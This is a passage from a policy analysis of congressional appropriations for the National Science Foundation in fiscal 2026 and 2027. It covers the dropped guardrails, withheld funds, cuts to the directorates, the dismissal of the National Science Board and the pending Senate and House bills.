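The House Appropriations Committee approved its own bill on September 10 by 34 votes to 28, along party lines (O'Toole, *House Appropriations Committee Approves FY26 NSF Spending Bill*). The bill provided $7 billion for NSF, the same amount the House CJS subcommittee had approved in July (O'Toole, *House Appropriations Committee Releases NSF Spending Bill Text, Report*). The Senate bill provided $9 billion, and the final law provided $8.75 billion.

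Congress did not finish the bill before the fiscal year began. The government shut down for 43 days, and a stopgap law then funded it until January 30, according to COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). On January 5, negotiators released a compromise in a package with the energy and water bill and the interior and environment bill.

The House first approved the terms of debate, which allowed no amendments on the floor, by 214 votes to 212. The House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 6938* (2026) lists 40 amendments that members had filed, none of which would have restored NSF's cancelled grants. Joe Neguse, a Colorado Democrat, filed the one that came closest to a dispute over NSF. It would have required the agency to support the continued operation of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, a Colorado laboratory that NSF funds, but the Rules Committee refused to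 allow a vote.

The House passed the package 397 to 28 on January 8, the Senate passed it 82 to 15 a week later, and it became law on January 23. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports that the administration had declared its support on January 7. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Summary* calls the result a rejection of Trump's "draconian, misguided funding cuts". That is accurate for the total, which was more than twice what the White House had requested. But the negotiators had removed several of the Senate's restrictions, which may have made the bill easier for the administration to support.

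### What survived and what the negotiators dropped

The final law omits the new rule on grant terminations. Section 505 now ends with the eighth item, with no "or" before it, perhaps because someone deleted the ninth in a hurry. The negotiators also dropped the separate notice of layoffs and the July 1 cutoff. NSF must still notify the appropriators before it reorganizes offices or cuts its personnel by 5 percent, but a smaller round of layoffs might not require notice.

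| Provision for NSF | Senate committee, July 2025 | Final agreement, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days' notice before ending awards over agency priorities | Bill text | Dropped |
| Notice of layoffs | Bill text (30 days); report language (90 days) | Separate clause dropped from bill text |
| 30 days' notice of reorganizations | Bill text, repeated in report language | Bill text |
| Detailed spending plan within 45 days | Bill text | Bill text |
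| Limits on transfers between accounts | Bill text: 3% out, 6% in | Bill text: 5% out, 10% in |
| Freeze on indirect cost rates | Bill text | Bill text |
| Minimum amounts for education programs | Bill text, using a table in the report | Bill text, using a table in the explanatory statement |
| 5 percent limit on cuts to any directorate | None | Report language |
| Floors for AI research and SBE; $30 million for NAIRR | Report language | Not in bill text |

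Congress limited the Energy Department's terminations of awards but set no equivalent limit for NSF, even though the same package funded both agencies. A separate subcommittee drafts the Energy Department's bill, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the Energy Department provision suggests that such a limit was politically possible in January 2026.

The CJS negotiators also wrote binding conditions for other agencies. They froze the remaining money that the Justice Department had reprogrammed for the FBI's headquarters until the bureau submitted completed architectural plans. They kept a clause barring the EEOC from restructuring its workforce before notifying the appropriators. For NSF, they relied on the general notice rule in section 505.

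The NSF policy that Congress most clearly rejected was the 15 percent cap on universities' indirect costs, or overhead payments, which the agency had adopted in May 2025. The Senate bill required the agency to keep using the rates negotiated with each university, as it had in fiscal 2024, and barred it from spending money even to develop a change. Congress kept these restrictions in the final law. Universities had lobbied hard against the cap, which affected institutions in every state, while fewer Republicans defended the terminated grants.

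The 5 percent limit on cuts to any directorate is weaker because it is in the explanatory statement, not the act. The National Academies' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026) reprints the provision that gives the statement the same effect as one from a House-Senate conference committee, so the limit is still report language and not law. Congress made the statement's education table binding, using the Senate's wording, but included no such wording for the research account.

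If NSF follows the limit, it cannot pay for a large expansion of AI by dismantling the social sciences. The limit protects more of the agency than the Senate's floor for SBE did, although it allows a small cut to SBE. But it applies only to each directorate's total budget, so NSF could stop funding misinformation research and spend the same amount on other social science. NSF could also abolish the divisions inside a directorate without reducing the directorate's budget, if it gave notice.

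The act's provisions for NSF do not mention artificial intelligence. Appropriators normally expect agencies to follow a committee report unless the final statement changes it, so the Senate's passages on AI research, NAIRR and interpretability could still guide NSF. Enactment did not make those passages legally binding, and they concerned future research. A scientist who had lost a grant for a deepfake detector could apply for a new grant, but NSF still had a policy against funding work to combat misinformation, and the new law did not require the agency to change it.

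## What the agency did in 2026 and how the appropriators answered

The fiscal 2026 law gave NSF nearly as much money as the year before but did much less to control when the agency spent the money and on what. By the end of the fiscal year on September 30, NSF had made 28 percent fewer awards than in 2025 and had cut all six of its traditional research directorates by more than Congress had allowed. President Trump had also dismissed NSF's entire governing board.

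### The cancelled grants in court

Congress did not order NSF to restore the grants the agency had cancelled in 2025, but some researchers recovered theirs through the courts. In June 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ordered NSF to reinstate grants to University of California researchers that it had ended by form letter. That August, she ordered it to restore about 300 more that it had suspended at the university's Los Angeles campus. In September, Judge Allison Burroughs in Boston overturned the termination of Harvard's federal research grants, which included nearly 200 from NSF. The government appealed both judges' rulings, so these researchers could not count on keeping the money.

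Other plaintiffs were less successful. In August 2025, Judge John Cronan refused to order NSF to reinstate grants while the sixteen states' suit continued. He reasoned that such claims probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears disputes over government contracts and mostly awards money. The judge in the physics teachers' case also declined to order reinstatement.

A researcher's chances of getting a grant back therefore depended heavily on who had sued. Neither Lin nor Burroughs singled out misinformation or AI. Their orders could help a misinformation researcher at Berkeley, but not the team building a deepfake detector in Rochester or the holder of the AI literacy grant in Colorado. NSF last updated its public list of terminations in June 2025, so the list cannot show how many awards were reinstated or what they were about.

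### The money NSF did not award

NSF committed $6.4 billion in research funds in fiscal 2026, down from $8.3 billion in 2025, according to AIP's *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026), which used data from Grant Witness volunteers. The number of awards fell from 10,937 in 2024 to 8,647 in 2025 and 6,218 in 2026. The 2025 baseline was already low because that was the year of the mass terminations.

Estimates of how much NSF left unspent range from just over $1 billion to $1.7 billion. The New York Times reported that the agency had withheld $1.4 billion. The highest figure is an estimate of the research funding that would remain at the end of the year, almost a quarter of the $7.18 billion research account. It comes from a document that OMB, the White House's budget office, approved in August to release NSF's money, so OMB expected a large carryover at least a month before the year ended.

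NSF spokesman Mike England confirmed to the New York Times that the agency had held money back "to invest in agency priorities that are aligned with broader administration initiatives". He did not name the initiatives in that remark. Earlier in the year, *Nature* had reported that NSF was withholding about $1 billion for the Grand Research Challenges, a program of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

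The delay does not by itself break the spending law, because Congress gives NSF two years to use its research money. The agency therefore did not have to return the unspent part to the Treasury in September (Quinn, 2026, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*). But researchers went without grants in the meantime. Scott Delaney, a co-founder of Grant Witness, told Quinn that NSF had effectively finished making awards for the year by mid-September. The data support him, since the award count was already about 6,200 with two weeks to go.

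The appropriators could do little to prevent this. They set the size of the research account but no schedule for spending it. If NSF moves the leftover money to another program in 2027, section 505 may require a letter 30 days beforehand, but the senators cannot use that clause to block the move.

NIH spent its entire budget for outside research, around $34 billion, despite a slow start. Noam Ross, another co-founder of Grant Witness, told AIP that the contrast shows "how important congressional restraints and directions in appropriations bills are". He may be right, but the agencies' deadlines could also explain the contrast. NIH had a reason to hurry because it would lose any unspent money on September 30, while NSF had a two-year deadline.

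### Cuts to the research directorates

The appropriators relied mainly on a 5 percent limit on cuts to any directorate to keep NSF from being reshaped from within, but the agency did not follow it. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compared NSF's current plan for 2026 with its 2024 budget. Joel Widder has advocated for NSF throughout his career and does so here, but the comparison is unusually straightforward because the research account was the same size in both years.

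| Part of NSF's research account | Change, fiscal 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Social, behavioral and economic sciences (SBE) | −40% |
| Biology | −27% |
| Geosciences, without polar programs | −22% |
| Engineering | −17% |
| All six traditional directorates together | −16% ($860 million) |
| Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) | +46% ($283 million) |

The other two traditional directorates, computing and the mathematical and physical sciences, also fell by more than 5 percent. TIP, which NSF created in 2022 to turn research into products, was the only directorate to grow. Its gain accounts for about a third of what the others lost. Most of the rest went to cross-agency activities, mission support and polar programs.

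NSF could not blame Congress for these cuts, because Congress had kept the research account level. The limit was not legally binding, since the negotiators had put it in the explanatory statement and not in the act. The cut to the Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences directorate (SBE) matters most for misinformation research. NSF also cut the computing directorate, despite the administration's enthusiasm for AI.

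In June, *Science* reported cuts of 20 to 30 percent, and sometimes more, to hundreds of NSF's core programs, according to Widder. Program officers learned of the cuts months after the 2026 appropriation had become law. One internal memo instructed staff to withdraw awards they had already recommended and not to tell the applicants. *Science*'s sources suspected that the money was going to X-Labs, a $1.5 billion TIP initiative that pays research teams under contracts with milestones. X-Labs does not appear in the appropriation, and NSF has not explained the cuts. The Grand Research Challenges are another reported destination for the money, but neither destination has been firmly established.

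NSF also completed much of the restructuring it had announced in May 2025. It replaced its 37 divisions with sections and took away the supervisory jobs of scientists on loan from universities. About a third of the staff had left since the start of 2025.

SBE itself may be abolished. The White House proposed closing it in fiscal 2027 and spreading any remaining work among the other directorates, but NSF began to act before that fiscal year started. COSSA's *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026) reports that on August 17 NSF published 12 calls for proposals in basic research across its directorates, but none for SBE. Widder reports that NSF's leaders have told staff the directorate will be dissolved.

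Congress did intervene successfully at least once. In June, it rescued a federally funded ocean research network from the administration's cuts (Mulkey, 2026, *One federal research network got a reprieve. Others may not*). An established network is easier to defend than grants an agency has not yet awarded, because people can see what would close.

### The missing director and the dismissed board

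In March 2026, Trump nominated Jim O'Neill, a former acting director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to lead NSF. The nomination went to the Senate's health and education committee, not to the appropriators. The committee had not scheduled a hearing by early May, according to AIP's *The Week of May 4, 2026* (2026). In September, more than 16 months after Sethuraman Panchanathan resigned, NSF still had an acting director.

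By then, the agency also had no board, because the White House had dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board on April 24. The board's duties include approving major awards. Members received a notice that their positions were "terminated, effective immediately", according to PBS's *Trump fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*. AIP reported that the board had cancelled an April 16 meeting, at which it had planned to discuss its next election, and never rescheduled it.

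*Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder 2026) traces the board's weakness to 2012, when Congress stopped requiring Senate confirmation of its members. Confirmation might not have kept the members in their jobs, since Trump has also dismissed Senate-confirmed members of other independent bodies. But it would have given senators a vote on the board's new members. All the seats were still empty when Widder wrote in September.

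The first objections in Congress came from Democrats. Maria Cantwell, of the Senate Commerce Committee, called the firings "a dangerous attack on the institutions and expertise that drive American innovation". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, suggested that Trump might want a board of loyalists. In mid-May, Senate and House Democrats sent protest letters to the White House and NSF's leaders, according to the Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026).

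Thirteen former NSF directors and board chairs asked the Senate to "act expeditiously" on a director and the White House to "quickly seat" a new board.

### The fiscal 2027 bills

The White House had asked in April to cut NSF's budget deeply again, to $3.96 billion, and to concentrate the money on AI, quantum science and the Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science program centered on the Energy Department. Widder calculates that under this budget NSF would fund about 7 percent of grant applications, down from 19 percent.

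| | White House request | House bill | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF total | $3.96 billion | $7 billion | $8.83 billion |
| Change from fiscal 2026 | −55% | −20% | +1% |
| Position on SBE | Abolish it | None | Keep it |
| Stage reached | Sent to Congress in April | Approved in committee, May 13 | Published November 12, no markup |

O'Toole reported in *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut* that the House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28. The bill would cut $736 million from the research account, which gives NSF another reason to shrink programs the administration dislikes. Rosa DeLauro, the committee's senior Democrat, said it "weakens our scientific competitiveness".

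The Senate Appropriations Committee published its draft after the midterm elections, more than a month into the new fiscal year. In the overview of the explanatory statement, the committee lists AI, quantum information science, and weather and climate research as fields that make the country more competitive. A summary by the committee's Republicans also presents NSF's budget as a way to stay ahead in AI and other advanced technologies. The senators and the White House still do not disagree on this subject.

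The committee and the administration disagree about how NSF treats the rest of science. According to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by Irene Ngun for the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, the committee explicitly rejects abolishing SBE. It also notes that the administration did not comply with the earlier limit on cuts to directorates, and it sets requirements for publishing funding opportunities on time. The committee expresses alarm at the dismissal of the whole National Science Board and keeps the board's budget at $5 million rather than cutting it to $3 million, as the White House wanted.

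These are the committee's most direct criticisms of NSF's conduct since the 2025 terminations, and they appeared under a Republican chair. But Ngun describes the passages on SBE, the directorates and the timing of funding opportunities as report language, and NSF disregarded report language in 2026. For Justice Department grants to local law enforcement, the committee instead put a provision in the bill itself to ensure that the money goes out in a "timely, orderly, and predictable manner".

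The draft has no legal force. The committee prepared it for a markup and labeled it "a draft for use of the Committee and its Staff only" on the cover page. The bill number is blank and the date is still in June, which suggests that the committee had hoped to act months earlier. A bipartisan majority of the committee approved the previous year's bill, but no such majority has approved the new text. For now, it is the Senate's opening position in negotiations with the House.

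Those negotiations have little time left. The continuing resolution funding the government expires on December 11, and Congress had enacted none of the 12 annual spending bills by mid-November, according to COSSA's *Senate Appropriations Bills Reject Administration’s Proposed Cuts to Science Funding* (2026). The University of Washington reported that some Democrats want the war in Iran to end before they agree to a final deal. OMB's director, Russell Vought, has also asked for tens of billions of dollars for air traffic control.

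The election may also change who finishes the bill. Democrats won both chambers and took the seats of two Republicans on the CJS subcommittee, Susan Collins of Maine and Lindsey Graham of South Carolina. Patty Murray is expected to replace Collins as chair of the full committee in January, and Chris Van Hollen would be in line to lead the subcommittee. COSSA notes that the new majority could rewrite the bill if it slips into 2027. The bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

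### Two judgments of the appropriators

Observers disagree about how well the appropriators have served NSF. Widder argued in September that the agency had lost its standing with the White House but that the appropriations committees "never stopped defending it". His main evidence is the January 2026 law, in which Congress refused a 57 percent cut. The Stand Up for Science Foundation puts more weight on enforcement. Ngun writes that without stronger guardrails, research agencies will remain exposed to the administration's attempts to shrink, delay and redirect their funding.

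Widder's judgment holds up well for the total budget and the Senate. It is too generous to the House committee, which proposed cuts of 23 and 20 percent in successive years, though both bills gave NSF far more than the White House wanted. It also barely covers what happens to the money after Congress provides it. Widder's own December figures, which show every traditional directorate below the limit, are some of the best evidence for the foundation's complaint.

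The appropriators had stronger tools. They could write the directorate limit into the act, as they had done with the minimum amounts for NSF's education programs, or withhold part of NSF's operations budget until it complies. Such provisions are hard to enact because both chambers and the President must accept them, and in January 2026 the negotiators gave up the proposed notice of grant terminations. But the senators now know that NSF will disregard a limit that appears only in the explanatory statement.
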